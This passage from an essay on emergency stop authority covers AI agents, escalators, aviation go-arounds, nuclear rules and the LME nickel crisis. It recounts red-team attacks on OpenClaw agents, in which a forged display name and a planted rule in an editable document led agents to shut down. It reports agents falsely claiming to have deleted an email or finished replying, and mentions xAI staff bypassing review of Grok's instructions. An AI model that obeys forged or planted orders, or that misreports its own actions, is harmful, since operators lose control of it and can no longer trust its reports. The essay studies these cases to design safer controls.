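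### Checking who gave the order

Perez's example of a stranger copying an owner's display name comes from a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents built on OpenClaw. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents of Chaos* that the trick failed the first time. The researcher changed his name in a chat channel where the agent already treated him as suspicious, and the agent detected that his permanent user ID didn't match the owner's. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. This time it relied on his name and tone, and accepted his order to shut down.

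Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but call this a partial fix because it works only on that chat service. The experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. Even so, designers have little reason to leave the check to a model that can be talked into a wrong answer when ordinary software can compare two ID numbers.

In another case from the same experiment, a researcher persuaded an agent to keep its rules in an online document that he could edit. He then added a "security test day" on which the agent should shut down other agents, and it tried to do so. This attack would fail if agents ignored stop orders given in conversation and only the control software could halt them.

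Checking identity delays a stop, and the cost of the delay depends on how fast losses mount. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds. For the refund agent, it adds $200 of overpayments to each genuine, justified stop, while a forged stop costs $15,000. The check saves money if there would otherwise be more than one forged order for every 75 genuine ones. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, 30 seconds cost about $5.1 million. With the illustrative $2 million cost of a needless stop, the check would save money only if forged orders outnumbered genuine ones by more than two and a half to one.

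The retailer can avoid most of this delay by checking identity before the emergency. The operator logs in with her security key when her shift begins, and that session can issue stop orders until it ends. At two in the morning she presses one button, and the software attaches her verified ID to the order. Cloudflare's November outage supports this arrangement, because people with open sessions kept their access while others couldn't get in. Someone else could use her laptop if she leaves it unattended, so the screen can still lock as usual, with the stop button available on the locked screen like emergency calls on a phone. The retailer would have to accept that a passer-by could press it.

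For broader actions, such as shutting down every agent, a second touch of the security key is probably worth the few seconds it takes.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

A kill switch can fail even when operators have full access to it. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed software vulnerability. Staff turned off an internal testing tool because it couldn't handle the change and nobody needed it at the time. They used a kill switch built to disable faulty firewall rules quickly.

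Cloudflare (2025) says it had used this switch in several earlier incidents and that staff followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but a years-old bug made other code crash when it tried to read the skipped rule's result, which didn't exist. The order reached the whole network within about a minute, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors. Staff reversed the order 24 minutes after sending it.

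The engineering blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) counts the outage as harm from a system designed to improve reliability. Seventeen days earlier, Cloudflare had listed more global kill switches among its remedies for the November outage. That plan was reasonable, but each new switch needs testing on every kind of target it may have to stop. A successful test on the refund agent doesn't show that the same switch works on an agent waiting for another agent's reply. The test also has to cover neighbouring systems, because Cloudflare's switch worked correctly and the crash came afterwards.

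Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. An emergency stop usually can't wait for a gradual release. With ten refund agents, the operator might stop one, watch it for a few seconds and then stop the rest. If even that is too slow, she has to rely on tests done beforehand.

### A night drill

The retailer can test all of this by running a drill on a live team of agents, such as an email agent that passes on refund requests, three refund agents and an agent that sends follow-up messages. An observer picks a night at random and tells only the security team and the senior approver, who agrees not to answer his phone. The operator and her deputy know that drills happen but not when. The observer plants a fault that makes the refund agents pay some test customers twice. Because the agents are live, the drill tests a real stop,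 and the losses are tiny because the payments, though real, are small and go to accounts the retailer controls.

Earlier that evening, the observer also sends a stop order from a chat account with the operator's display name, which should not stop anything. In some drills, the observer blocks the normal login service so the operator has to open the envelope. Everyone knows a code word that ends the drill at once if a real emergency begins.

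The operator may, on her own authority, stop every agent that can reach the refund agents, so it should make no difference if the approver doesn't respond. If she waits for him to call back, the retailer has learned that in practice the stop depends on an approval its rules don't require. A separate drill should cover shutting down all agents, which she may do only after trying to reach the duty managers.

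The observer then measures the time from her order to the agents' last action, including anything they had scheduled. By default, OpenClaw wakes its agents every 30 minutes to check a to-do list, and it can run other jobs at set times in separate sessions. If the last refund leaves at 2:34 but a follow-up message goes out at 3:00, an order given at 2:32 took 28 minutes to work, not two. The observer should keep watching until every scheduled job has come due once.

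The times must come from the payment provider and the mail server, because agents' reports are unreliable. One agent in Shapira and colleagues' experiment reported deleting a secret email that its owner could still see in the mailbox. The same agent said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept replying.

Next, the observer tests the fallback. Staff pay ten waiting refunds by hand, and someone tries a test card from the list of stolen cards. The agents should stay off for more than an hour before the card test so that the list's hourly entries have lapsed.

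An auditor could use these criteria, with the numbers changed to suit the system:

| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The operator stops the agents with what she has to hand | Anyone else has to grant, unlock or confirm something |
| Start of fault to last double payment | Within 50 minutes | More than 50 minutes |
| Order to last action by any agent | Within 5 minutes, according to outside records | Longer, or only the agents' own reports support it |
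| What kept running | Only activities on a list written before the drill | Anything else |
| Fallback | Staff pay all ten refunds correctly within an hour, and the stolen card is refused | A refund is late, wrong or paid twice, or the card works |
| Forged order | It has no effect, and the security team receives an alert | It stops an agent, or nobody hears of it |
| Emergency account, if used | The alert arrives within 5 minutes, and only the new password works the next day | No alert, or the old password still works |

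The drill should count as failed if any row fails, because one missing role can keep the agents running even if everything else works. Averaging the rows into a score would hide such a failure. The retailer should repair the fault and repeat the drill within a month.

Drills are a good way to find particular faults, but passing them is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If the stop works only nine times in ten, the retailer still has a 66% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row. Ruling out a success rate of 90% or lower with 95% confidence would take 29 consecutive passes, or more than seven years of quarterly drills.

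Small checks can supply some of the missing evidence. If every operator sends a stop order to a dummy agent at the start of each shift, a company with three shifts a day will have 29 results within ten days. These checks test only the login, the button and the control software, so they don't replace the night drill. But they will catch an expired password or a missing role before an emergency, and a new fault in the login system by the next shift change.

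## Why people with authority to stop do not use it

An operator who has permission to stop a faulty system can still leave it running. Anyone could press the red stop button at Davis station without a login or approval, yet riders walked past it for more than twenty minutes while Steven McCluskey lay trapped.

### The Davis escalator before and after a campaign

Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people passed McCluskey before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. According to press reports that Perez cites, two of them pulled at him briefly and then moved on. They recognised that he was in trouble, but it may not have occurred to them that they could switch off the escalator.

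After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority, the MBTA, ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and she hurt her hand. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) describes how, this time, the person ahead of her pressed the button. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

The second accident is good evidence that an ordinary rider can find the button and use it quickly, but weak evidence that the campaign was the reason. News coverage of the death may have taught riders as much as the posters did, and the woman had someone just in front of her. Some riders would have pressed the button even without a campaign. If they did so in half of such accidents, the chance of a quick stop in July would have been 50%.

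Riders had used these buttons before. In 2021, an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station failed and threw people on top of one another, and CBS News reported that a passenger found the button and pressed it. NBC10 Boston described a similar failure at the same station a decade earlier, when someone also pressed the stop button. The danger was unmistakable in both cases, while a man lying alone at the bottom of an escalator before dawn is easier to misread.

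To measure the campaign's effect, the MBTA would need the time from fall to stop for every entrapment before and after the campaign, including the minor ones that the news doesn't cover.

### Unstable landing approaches

Airline pilots mostly continue to land from unstable approaches, even though airline policies generally require them to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away for another attempt. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its flight path, descending too steeply or not ready to land. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in about 3% of those, or about 12 out of every 400.

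Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, cite a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway. It concluded that a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away, could have prevented 83% of them. Their own project, for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, investigated why crews continue with the landing instead.

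The Presage Group, a research firm, surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach. In the past five years, some had only gone around (abandoned the landing), some had only landed, and some had done both. The survey randomly assigned the pilots who had done both to recall either a go-around or a landing. Because the assignment was random, comparing these two groups separates the effects of the situation from those of the pilot's personality.

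| Pilots' answers (average score) | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing anyway | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| The company would support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Confident of flying a go-around well (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Generally willing to challenge the crew (1–6) | 4.92 | 4.96 | No |
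| Company pressure to land affected the decision (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 | No |
| Commercial pressure, such as schedules, affected it (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Peer or professional pressure affected it (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| It was the right decision (1–6) | 5.74 | 3.51 | Yes |

Pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed most in how dangerous the approach seemed to them when they decided. Both groups were about equally confident of their flying and equally sure of the company's backing, but those who landed thought they could manage the problem. Many of them later regretted landing.

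Some of that gap may reflect real danger. The recalled go-arounds more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway, and randomly assigning pilots to groups can't balance the weather in past events. Pilots were also recalling events from about three years earlier, and those who went around had a reason to remember the approach as frightening. The two groups were very uneven for a random split, at 16% and 36% of the sample. If more pilots quit the survey when asked to recall a go-around, those who remained may have been unusual.

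The pilots also disagreed with the rule. Many policies require a stable approach by 1,000 feet, but pilots thought that being on the flight path by about 800 feet was enough, and that they could correct excess speed or descent down to about 500 feet. Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots lose respect for a single set of limits applied to all runways and weather. They suggest letting crews relax some limits within company guidelines, provided they agree before the descent begins. For example, a crew might allow ten seconds to touch down instead of seven on a long, dry runway, but not on a short, wet one.

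Experience then appears to confirm the pilots' view, because most unstable approaches end in a normal landing. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) calls the practice "insidious" for this reason. Its data for 2024–2025 indicate that an approach continued while unstable is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse outcome, presumably compared with a stable one. A pilot could still go a whole career without seeing the difference. If one stable approach in a million ended badly, and one unstable approach in 10,000, a pilot who flew 12 unstable approaches a year would expect a bad outcome about once in 830 years.

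Estimates of the share of accidents that involve unstable approaches vary widely. The Civil Aviation Authority quotes a historic figure of 66% of approach and landing accidents, while IATA, the airlines' trade body, gives 26% for 2016–2020 in *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*. The UK notice describes the recent trend as a concern, so the problem continued after the 2017 report.

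### Letting any employee recommend a shutdown

In a refinery, the person who first notices a leak may not know how to shut down the unit safely. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers have a narrower right, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but refusing does not shut down the unit.

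The rule that California adopted after the Chevron Richmond fire lets any employee recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge, a step between refusing work and ordering a shutdown. Perez notes that employees can recommend a partial or complete shutdown, and that the recommendation must be based on a process safety hazard. The rule took effect in October 2017 and covers only processes within petroleum refineries.

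This arrangement makes it easier to speak up. The employee doesn't have to be certain, know the shutdown sequence or take responsibility for the lost production. But the decision still rests with one operator, who may be as reluctant as a pilot to believe that the problem is serious. Finding out whether the rule has prevented accidents would require records of how many recommendations employees made, how many the operators accepted, and what happened when they rejected one.

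An organisation that copies the rule should set a deadline for the operator's answer. The retailer from the earlier sections could let any employee start the 20-minute countdown that follows an alert on total refunds. The software would then suspend the refund agent unless the operator showed in time that it was working properly, so a faulty agent would stop even if the operator were asleep. If the employee was wrong, the operator would usually spend 12 minutes investigating, and the retailer would avoid a stop that costs $15,000.

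### Causes and remedies

People hold back for different reasons, and a remedy that addresses one reason may not address another. For example, a promise of protection won't help an operator who doesn't think anything is wrong.

| Cause | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear signal | A numeric trigger people accept, with an alert that repeats | Moderate: a large survey supports the cause, but the remedy's effect is mostly expected, not measured |
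| Production pressure | A loss limit and a priority that managers set in advance | Weak |
| Fear of blame | Protection from retaliation, and public backing for needless stops | Weak, and probably not enough alone |
| Deference | Required readings spoken aloud, and a right to stop without the senior person's agreement | Suggestive |
| Belief that someone else will act | One named person, with a deputy who takes over on a timer | Mostly individual cases |

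#### Unclear signals

Even with a numeric trigger, people often fail to act on an ambiguous danger. Landing approaches already have such triggers, and crews ignore them about 97% of the time. Someone still has to notice that the aircraft has crossed the limit and then decide that this particular case matters.

Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic systems that monitor the approach and warn the crew, which they think could be the most effective measure. These would work like terrain warnings, which keep sounding until the danger has passed. A single call at 1,000 feet draws attention only once. A pilot who replies "Landing" may then treat the decision as final, although the crew can still go around until they deploy the thrust reversers after touchdown.

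For the retailer, this means an alert that shows the fact ("refunds are at 2.3 times the normal rate") and repeats every few minutes while it remains true. Clearing the alert once should not silence it for the night, and the operator should have to decide again if the rate keeps rising.

The trigger for a stop also has to be credible. If seven alerts in ten are false, operators will learn to discount them, much as pilots discount a height limit they consider too strict. A company can raise the threshold or use a better measure, such as flagging two payments against the same order number, but it shouldn't keep a strict rule on paper while everyone follows a looser one.

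#### Production pressure

The pilots rated company pressure as a very weak influence on their decisions, and the scores were almost the same in both groups. Commercial pressure had a slightly greater influence on those who landed. They rated their own experience as the strongest influence.

People may not notice the pressure they work under, or may not like to admit it, so these answers don't rule out production pressure as a cause. Pilots who landed were also slightly more reluctant to deal with the demands of a go-around. A go-around means extra work for the crew, just as halting an automated refund agent leaves staff with a queue of customers. The reluctance is presumably greater where a restart is long and costly.

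The remedy is to settle the trade-off before anyone is under pressure. The retailer has already decided that it can absorb a loss of $20,000. If the night operator knows that figure, she doesn't have to guess how large a loss her manager would accept to avoid a stop. This works only if managers leave the limit alone when it proves inconvenient, and the go-around research does not measure how often they do.

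#### Fear of blame

Fear of punishment was not the main problem among these pilots. In each group, 3% to 7% said their company reprimanded crews for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for continuing an unstable approach. Both groups expected the company to support a go-around. Yet the industry's rate of go-arounds was about 3%.

This result suggests that a non-retaliation policy alone may not solve the problem. Such a policy is still necessary, and the offshore drilling rules include one, because a whole shift can learn to stay quiet after one person is punished for stopping work. But airline pilots have a written rule that requires them to go around. A night operator who suspends a profitable system on her own judgment is more exposed to blame, so it may matter more to her than to pilots.

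It is easy to publicly support someone who was right to stop a system. The MBTA praised the rider who pressed the button in July, according to Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). Employees learn more from what happens after a needless stop. The retailer's head of operations could write to the whole team the next morning, state the $15,000 cost, and say that the operator made a reasonable decision with the information she had. He should also count the cost as an expense of running the system and not charge it to her department.

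Companies can also say too little when someone should have stopped but didn't. Pilots who had landed from unstable approaches reported little support and little criticism from their company, with average scores of about 2.2 out of 6 for each. Many companies apparently didn't react at all. Blajev and Curtis recommend following up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The retailer can do the same whenever an alert crosses the threshold and nobody stops the agent, even if the fault turns out to be harmless.

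#### Deference

Someone may see the danger and wait for a more senior person to react. In Blajev and Curtis's survey of pilots, 56% of those who abandoned the landing and went around recalled someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who landed. Pilots who landed also felt more inhibited by the authority structure in the cockpit. But the two groups scored nearly the same on general willingness to challenge the crew, so the survey doesn't support the simple explanation that co-pilots were timid.

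Prompting may well help, but the survey can't prove it, because a more dangerous approach makes both a prompt and a go-around more likely.

One practical remedy is to replace opinions with required statements. With a conditional cockpit call, the monitoring pilot speaks only if something is wrong. His silence may mean that the aircraft is stable, that he missed the problem, or that he does not want to contradict the captain. He must make an active call on every approach, so a missing call is a warning. Reading out a speed also takes less courage than telling a captain that he is flying badly.

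The retailer's deputy could read the refund rate aloud, or post it, at fixed times each night. "Refunds are at 2.3 times normal, and the limit is 2" is easier to say to a senior colleague than "I think you should stop the agent." The deputy also needs the right to stop the agent himself if the colleague does nothing.

#### The belief that someone else will act

At Davis station, each rider could assume that somebody else had called for help. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, a tendency with many exceptions. Perez cites a study by Philpot and colleagues of CCTV footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Those conflicts were visible, so the finding may not apply to a quiet emergency or an alert in a chat channel.

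Staff can act quickly when they know an emergency is theirs to deal with. At Washington's Rhode Island Avenue station, the station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider fell backwards on one, according to *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) by WMSC, the city's rail safety regulator. This is one case, and the manager may simply have had a good view, but it is still a reasonable model for an organisation that can choose whom to alert.

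Adding recipients can make an alert less reliable. Suppose twelve people receive it and each has a 10% chance of acting. If they decide independently, someone will act 72% of the time. If knowing that eleven others have seen the alert lowers each person's chance to 3%, someone will act only 31% of the time. One named operator who responds 90% of the time is more reliable than either group. The alert should therefore page only her at first, then her deputy if she hasn't acknowledged it within five minutes. Other people can see the alert, but it should show them who is responsible for responding.

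#### Practising the decision

Practice is the usual remedy for hesitation, but it matters what people practise. Pilots who landed were as confident that they could fly a go-around as those who went around, so more training in the manoeuvre would probably not have changed their minds. They needed practice in deciding to abandon an approach even when they could probably rescue it.

A drill in which the refund agent obviously pays everyone twice mainly tests whether the stop button works. Some drills should use a fault that is hard to recognise, such as a refund rate that creeps up during a real product recall. The observer can record what the operator knew at each point and when the rule first required a stop. Other drills should contain no fault, so that operators experience a needless stop and see how their managers react.

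### Whether easy stopping leads to constant stopping

Pilots can abandon a landing and go around on every approach, and companies rarely punish them for it, but crews do so in only about one in thirty of the cases where their own rules require it. This contradicts managers' common worry that people will stop all the time if stopping is easy and carries no penalty. Some people might still stop a system as a prank, but a recorded login should deter most of them.

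The objection is stronger when stopping is dangerous. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If crews went around on all 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000, as the rule requires, they would fly 388 more go-arounds than they do now, and about 39 of those might be hazardous. Blajev and Curtis accept that a go-around makes sense only when continuing is riskier. They recommend removing very low-risk approaches from the rule, which should make full compliance safer and easier to achieve.

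For the refund agent, a needless stop costs money but is otherwise fairly safe. Using the earlier figures, a real fault left running from 2:40 until the day shift costs $128,000, while a needless stop costs $15,000. If the operator still can't tell at 2:40 whether the fault is real, stopping is the better choice if she thinks the chance that it is real is above about 10%. At that threshold, the retailer would break even, with between eight and nine needless stops for every justified one.

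A fairly high share of needless stops can therefore reflect good judgment. The retailer should worry if the total cost of needless stops approaches the losses that justified stops prevent. It should then examine the alert first. If one operator stops the agent far more often than her colleagues on similar alerts, she may need retraining, or her colleagues may be stopping it too rarely.

### Signs that the authority is nominal

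An auditor can often tell from ordinary records whether operators use their authority to stop a system. The simplest sign that they do not is a log with no stops, but the auditor also needs to know how many occasions there were to stop. If 30% of the retailer's refund alerts are real, there is a 34% chance that three alerts in a row will all be false, so a month with three alerts and no stops does not show that operators are ignoring faults. The chance that ten in a row are all false is under 3%. If there are a hundred alerts and no stops, operators are almost certainly leaving real faults alone.

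The auditor should therefore count every time the system crossed the threshold for stopping and calculate how often someone stopped it. Managers' impressions are a poor substitute for this count. Of the 128 airline managers in a companion survey, 54 estimated how often their own crews complied with the go-around rule, and their average answer was 34%, more than ten times the industry rate. Managers across the industry may be even less aware of the actual rate, because few of those who visited the survey's website completed it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

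The way a company collects its data can hide how often people fail to use their authority to stop. Most airline policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds a single limit, but many flight-data programmes report only approaches that exceed more than one. Crews could reasonably conclude that management doesn't care about approaches that exceed just one. At the retailer, the auditor should check that the threshold for recording an event is no higher than the threshold for acting on it.

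A log in which every stop was justified is another bad sign, because it suggests that operators wait until they are certain, by which time some of the harm has happened. The auditor can also compare shifts. If night alerts are as serious as daytime ones but nearly all the stops happen while the refunds manager is in the building, operators are probably treating his presence as approval to stop.

The people who know about a problem may not have the authority to fix it. In the managers' survey, those most worried about compliance were more likely to be in jobs where they could only make recommendations, and they felt less comfortable raising the subject with senior management. An auditor who talks only to the head of operations may not hear their concerns.

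The clearest sign that an operator doubts her authority to stop a system is that she asks before acting. Phone records and chat logs will show this, typically as a question such as "OK if I suspend refunds?" a few minutes before the stop. A manager who quickly answers yes may think he is helping, but this teaches her to ask again next time. He should tell her that the decision is hers, and the organisation should find out why she thought it wasn't.

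## Limiting and reviewing emergency actions

A company can let an operator decide on her own and still review her decision afterwards. If one person can suspend a profitable system in the middle of the night, the company needs to know what she did, and someone more senior has to take over the decision fairly soon. The hard part is arranging the review and handover so that she never has to wait for them before acting.

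### Review without approval

Suppose the operator caps the refund agent's payments at 2:20 and suspends it at 2:32. The review could then go like this:

1. The control software records her verified ID, the times, what she did and what her screen showed. She writes nothing until the payments have stopped.
2. The software alerts the people listed in the authority table.
3. The cap expires after four hours, as the table sets out, unless someone more senior, here the refunds manager, renews it.
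4. Within five working days, on a date the software sets when she acts, a colleague who took no part in the decision reviews it.

Any of these steps can bring back the need for approval if the company sets it up badly. Requiring her to complete a form before the button works delays the stop until she finishes the form. Less obviously, if the cap lapsed after ten minutes unless the refunds manager renewed it, she would still need his approval within ten minutes to keep it in place. The expiry time therefore has to be longer than it takes to reach him on a night when he is hard to find.

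### The US nuclear emergency rule

A US nuclear plant runs under a licence and technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how staff may operate the reactor. Before 1983, the rules allowed no departure from them, even in an emergency. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1982), proposed changing this after the accident at Three Mile Island. During that accident, staff needed to isolate tanks called accumulators to keep nitrogen out of the core. The specifications prohibited this while the cooling system was still under substantial pressure, because nobody had foreseen the situation when the plant was licensed.

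The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no equally protective action within the licence is immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the departure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer set of reactor rules, repeats both provisions and specifies that approval must come before the action.

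An ordinary reactor operator needs approval from one senior operator to depart from the specifications. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, explained that the NRC doesn't train or test ordinary operators on why the specifications matter. If a senior operator is already in the control room, approval may take no longer than a spoken sentence. A senior operator can also make the decision alone.

The NRC rejected a review group's recommendation to lengthen the chain of approval by requiring the most senior plant and NRC staff available to agree to any departure. It said that the licence and procedures already identified who was responsible for safe operation. Requiring NRC staff to agree would, in its view, amount to amending the licence during an emergency and would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. It added that the NRC staff on site might not be qualified to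 judge the action.

Approval chains like this tend to return after they are removed. By 2004, the NRC had approved an industry template for security plans under which a plant's emergency director, its highest-ranking official, needed a senior operator's approval to depart from the licence. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explained that this arrangement was optional. A senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior people are available, they make the decision, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a second person's agreement. The word "available" could cause delay, since a nervous operator could spend several minutes looking for someone more senior.

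Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the plant must then notify the NRC of what it did as soon as practical, and within one hour at most. While the event continues, it must also report worsening conditions, whether the protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour that staff don't understand. In its 1982 draft, the NRC had asked plants to call before acting when time permitted. The current rule leaves this out, which makes it harder for the call to turn into a request for permission.

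### Judging a decision on what people knew

The NRC said in 1982 that it would carefully review every use of the rule, but would penalise a plant only if its action was unreasonable in the circumstances of the emergency. It expected to disagree with some decisions without punishing them. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), a memo by the NRC's secretary, records that Commissioner Thomas Roberts made a similar point when voting for the proposal. The NRC also admitted that its draft gave plants little guidance on which situations qualified, and gave its own staff no standard for deciding when to enforce.

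It is hard to judge whether a stop was "reasonable" once everyone knows the outcome. The retailer can make this easier by giving the reviewer the record in two parts. He first sees only what the operator's screen showed up to the moment she acted, and writes down whether stopping was a reasonable choice. He then learns whether the fault was real.

An operator who sees a 40% chance of a real fault at 2:40 should stop the agent, because the retailer's threshold for stopping is 10%. Six in ten such stops will turn out to be needless. A reviewer who criticised every needless stop would therefore criticise most of these decisions even though they were correct, and operators already have enough reasons to fear blame.

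The review should still look at the outcome, because it may reveal a problem with the system. If the operator couldn't see that a product recall had begun that evening, the company should add recalls to her screen, which would be more useful than putting a note in her file.

### The Right-to-Override proposal

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes three levels of authority to pause software that controls a city's heating, electricity and traffic lights. More senior or more representative bodies could order longer pauses.

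| Who may act | Grounds | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | An immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal controller | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality has crossed a set threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board that includes community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

The engineer may pause the system before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible, but must log the pause, and a review follows. Everyone may use only fallbacks the city has already tested, such as fixed-time traffic signals that give pedestrians a turn in every cycle. A board that orders a hold must also require a plan to fix the problem and notify the public.

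The time limits make sense as a sequence, because four hours is usually enough to find a city official and 72 hours is enough to convene a board. But the grounds for a pause differ from level to level, so it isn't clear who would extend an engineer's pause if a safety fault took five hours to repair. Mushkani also doesn't specify whether the software restarts by itself when a pause expires. An organisation adopting the scheme should let the next level extend a pause on the original grounds, and keep the system paused until someone decides otherwise.

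Mushkani tested the idea in three computer simulations with synthetic data. In a power shortage, the standard controller cut power to customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as heavily as to other customers, relative to their demand. With the override, the ratio fell to 0.69, and the total cut stayed the same. In a community building, an override spared older visitors two hours of cold and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours. At road junctions, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds.

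The fallbacks treated people more fairly in the simulations, which is largely what Mushkani designed them to do. The results don't show whether an engineer would press the button, whether four hours is the right limit, or whether the reviews would be any good. City staff and community groups rehearsed the escalation rules in tabletop exercises, but no city has yet field-tested the scheme.

### Stopping a system and switching off a safeguard

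At all three levels of Mushkani's scheme, someone has the power to stop a system or move it to a tested fallback. The power to switch off a safeguard is different, even though the buttons for the two may be next to each other on a control screen.

Emergency rules can give operators broad authority to stop an automated system, but should strictly limit their authority to disable its safeguards. A faulty agent continues to do harm while an operator waits for permission to stop it. If she is instead waiting for permission to turn off the agent's automatic spending cut-off, the company remains protected, and the wait usually just delays work.

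The nuclear rules reflect this difference. A plant's operator has four hours to report that the protection system tripped while the reactor was running, but only one hour to report a departure from the plant's technical specifications or the declaration of an emergency. The emergency rule doesn't apply when the operator only wants to avoid an unnecessary shutdown. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate procedure for cases where complying with the licence would shut down a reactor with no benefit to safety. The operator then depends on the NRC agreeing not to enforce the condition.

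Sometimes a safeguard is causing the harm, as at Three Mile Island. In such cases, a good compromise is to require one quick approval from someone who understands the safeguard's purpose.

### The London Metal Exchange's night shift

In March 2022, night staff at the London Metal Exchange (LME) had the wrong emergency powers. They could switch off a safeguard without asking anyone but could not stop the market. The FCA, the UK regulator, describes this in its *Final Notice* (2025), which fined the exchange £9.2 million.

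The LME's electronic market opened at 1:00 a.m. London time. Until 7:30, two employees in Hong Kong usually monitored it, and sometimes only one did. As a safeguard, price bands rejected orders too far from a reference price. The night staff could move the reference price, widen the bands or suspend them. No written policy mentioned suspension. Staff had developed the practice over several years to let genuine trades through when prices moved quickly.

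Only senior managers at the LME could halt trading. They were off duty in Britain, but the night staff had phone numbers for Trading Operations managers who could take an emergency call. The LME gave little guidance on when to call, because managers didn't want to be "prescriptive". In practice, staff phoned about technical failures but reported large price moves by email, to mailboxes that nobody monitored overnight.

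On 7 March, nickel rose more than 65%. That morning, the Hong Kong team hesitated to suspend the price bands because some of the high prices might be errors, but London colleagues assured them it would be "fine". Senior managers and a special committee then discussed capping the price or suspending the market, and decided to wait. Nobody told the Hong Kong team about these discussions or asked it to phone if the price kept rising. The evening handover email warned the team that it might have to suspend the bands again.

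At 4:49 a.m. on 8 March, with nickel at $60,000 a tonne and traders complaining about rejected orders, the Hong Kong team suspended the bands. They emailed senior managers at 5:04. The price reached $101,365 at 6:08. Before the suspension, the wider band had limited the rise to $6,000 an hour. At that rate, the price could have reached only about $68,000 by 6:08, though staff might have widened the band again, as they had several times already.

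An LME board member happened to wake at about 5:30 and saw the nickel price on his phone. Senior managers were discussing it by 6:07 and halted nickel trading at 8:15. The exchange then cancelled that day's nickel trades, with a face value of about $13.4 billion. Trading didn't resume until 16 March.

Keeping the bands on might not have prevented the crisis. The FCA found that the largest cause was huge positions that traders held outside the exchange, where the LME couldn't see them. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) quotes the LME's reply that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. But the bands would have slowed the rise and given the managers who woke up to it more time.

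The nuclear rule would have worked considerably better here. The night staff would have needed one manager's approval by phone to suspend the bands, which would have stayed on while they waited. Even a rule requiring only a phone call within an hour would have alerted a manager by 5:49, when the price was a little over $70,000. An automatic expiry after 30 minutes would have restored the bands at 5:19. The 5:04 email was prompt, but it did not reach anyone who was awake.

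The LME's night staff should have been able to pause nickel trading briefly on their own authority, perhaps until a manager answered the phone. The LME had some reason to reserve this power for senior staff, because a needless pause in a world market is expensive. But its day shift had just watched the price rise by two-thirds, and the Shanghai exchange's automatic circuit breaker had halted nickel trading there by 1:22.

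The LME also had trouble finding out what had happened. Its senior managers learned on about 9 March that the bands had been suspended. The exchange didn't routinely keep a lasting record of the settings, so staff had to reconstruct the sequence and couldn't vouch for the accuracy of their account. The FCA learned of the suspension only on 19 May, and it couldn't review a decision that the LME hadn't recorded. The FCA doesn't suggest that the LME meant to mislead it.

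### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

The LME's night staff believed they were following normal practice, but someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bypassed a review that the company required. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, that person changed the standing instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa.

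VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that a change to Grok's instructions directed it to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented the review process for such changes, but it did not name the person or explain how they got around the review.

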